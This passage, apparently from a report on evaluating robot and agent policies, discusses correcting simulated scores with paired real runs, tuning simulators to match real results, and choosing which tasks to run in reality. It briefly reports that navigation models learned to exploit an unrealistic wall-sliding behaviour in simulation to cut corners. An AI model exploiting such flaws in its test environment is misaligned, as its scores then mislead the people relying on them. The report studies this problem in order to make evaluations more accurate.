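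| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Based on the variances alone, the savings in the first two rows should be about 48% and 35%. The actual savings are smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals are valid for small samples whatever the shape of the distribution, and allow for a wider range of values than a real score can take.

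In the last row, π0 had an average real score of 0.98. It almost never failed, which left hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so more simulated runs could not help. A team can detect this before running a large simulation by comparing the two variances on its first paired runs.

The researchers also raised the correlation without extra real runs. For each real starting position, they simulated 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square around it and averaged the scores, which removes much of the chance variation in the simulated results. For the diffusion policy, they also averaged the real scores over five starting positions per object, so its 60 paired results represent 300 real attempts.

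The assumption that the extra objects come from the same population as the real ones is harder to satisfy, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.777, below the real average of 0.825. If the extra objects are harder to pick up, the estimate is too low for the 120 real objects, and the confidence interval does not account for this error.

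*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for robot policies, with simulated scenes reconstructed from the real ones. A related method called control variates can give narrower intervals. But when Badithela and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a known average, its intervals missed that average more often than they should have as the number of simulated runs grew.

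### Tuning the simulator itself

Developers can adjust the simulator until its results match the real ones, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. An early example from robot navigation is *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019). The team scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, loaded the scans into a simulator called Habitat, and tested nine navigation models in both the room and the simulator. The real tests took 405 runs and 40.5 hours.

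At first, nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in simulation, while their real success rates differed widely. One reason was that a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped on contact. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the one with the highest correlation:

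| | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of path-weighted success | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order, of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The last row uses path-weighted success, which gives more credit for shorter routes. The best settings had no sliding and no movement error. Real robots do not move perfectly, so the better results without movement error suggest that the simulator modeled that error incorrectly.

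The researchers used the same nine models in the same room to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. Some of the 22 settings will match the nine real results better than others by luck, and picking the best match favours those. With nine models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 is about 0.41 to 0.97, before allowing for that selection. Turning off sliding is the more trustworthy change because there is a physical reason for it. Tuning also helps less with choosing a model than the correlations suggest. By path-weighted success, the same model ranked first in simulation before and after tuning, and it was also the best on the real robot. Tuning widened its simulated lead from 1 point to 6.

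Agreement can also improve when developers copy the real test conditions without searching for the settings that give the highest correlation. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real robot results and scores from an existing simulated benchmark, and 0.895 when the simulations matched the real set-up. This approach is less prone to fitting chance variation in the real scores, since nobody uses those scores to choose the settings.

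A tuned simulator may also be accurate only for the agents whose runs were used to tune it. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a simulator fitted to one policy's behaviour can stay wrong in situations that policy never reaches. For example, a new policy might push objects that the old one lifted, and the old recordings would not show how those objects slide.

Developers should therefore set aside some agents and some tasks before tuning, and report agreement only on those. If they have too few agents to set any aside permanently, they can tune on all but one, predict the omitted agent's real score, and repeat this for each agent. They have to redo the whole search each time, including the choice of settings, or the omitted agent will have influenced the result.

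### Choosing tasks for the real runs

A team that only wants to rank agents should avoid tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the information one attempt gives about its ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a rule based on this, which keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts.

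On seven benchmarks of coding, web browsing and other agent work, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The order of agents on the remaining tasks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the order on the full benchmark, and 0.87 in the worst case. Random subsets of the same size also had a high correlation on average, but it fell as low as 0.54. On the six benchmarks with cost data, the rule would save about $447 of the roughly $720 total cost per agent.

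These correlations are somewhat too high because the full benchmark includes the selected tasks. The rule also needs full results from five to ten earlier agents, and it can stop working when new, much stronger agents pass most of the selected tasks. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks of medium difficulty, and its correlation was 0.74.

A subset chosen this way gives the wrong average. In this invented example, a benchmark has 60 easy tasks, 30 middling ones and 10 hard ones:

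| Agent | Easy | Middling | Hard | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 5% | 72.5% |
| B | 97% | 70% | 10% | 80.2% |

The middling tasks correctly rank B above A, but they understate A's success rate by 22.5 points and exaggerate B's lead from 7.7 points to 20. Prediction-powered inference does not correct this if all the paired runs are on middling tasks, because the simulator's errors may differ on easy and hard ones. Ndzomga therefore advises reporting only rankings from the reduced set, or predicting the full score with a statistical model. Those predictions were much less reliable than the rankings when the test agents used different software from the earlier agents.

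A team that needs an average can still make some tasks more likely than others to be selected for real runs, as long as every task's probability of selection is known and above zero. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) divide each measured difference between simulated and real results by the task's probability of selection. If a task had a one-in-four chance of a real run, its difference counts four times, to make up for similar tasks that were not selected. They show that the best probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. For a simulator, this means more real runs on the kinds of task where it is often wrong. A team can estimate which kinds those are only after some initial real runs.

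They also work out how many real runs to buy. If the simulator's errors are equally likely on every task, the best share of tasks to run in reality is

√(cost ratio × E ÷ (V − E))

where the cost ratio is the price of a simulated run divided by that of a real one, E is the average squared error, and V is the variance of the real results. Suppose that a simulated run costs 1% as much as a real one, the agent passes half its tasks, and the simulator is wrong on 15% of them. Then E is 0.15, V is 0.25, and the team should run about one task in eight in reality. For the same money, the variance would be about 30% lower than with real runs alone. If the simulator were wrong on 24% of tasks, the share would rise to about half, and above 24.75% the team should stop using the simulator for this purpose.

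Some teams care more about where a policy fails than how often. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint on three real tasks. After each trial, a statistical model predicted the policy's score for every untested combination, and the researchers chose the next trial by how much it would reduce the model's uncertainty. Compared with random selection, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. Because the chosen trials are deliberately unrepresentative, a team that also wants the policy's average score should average the model's predictions over all combinations, not the trial scores.
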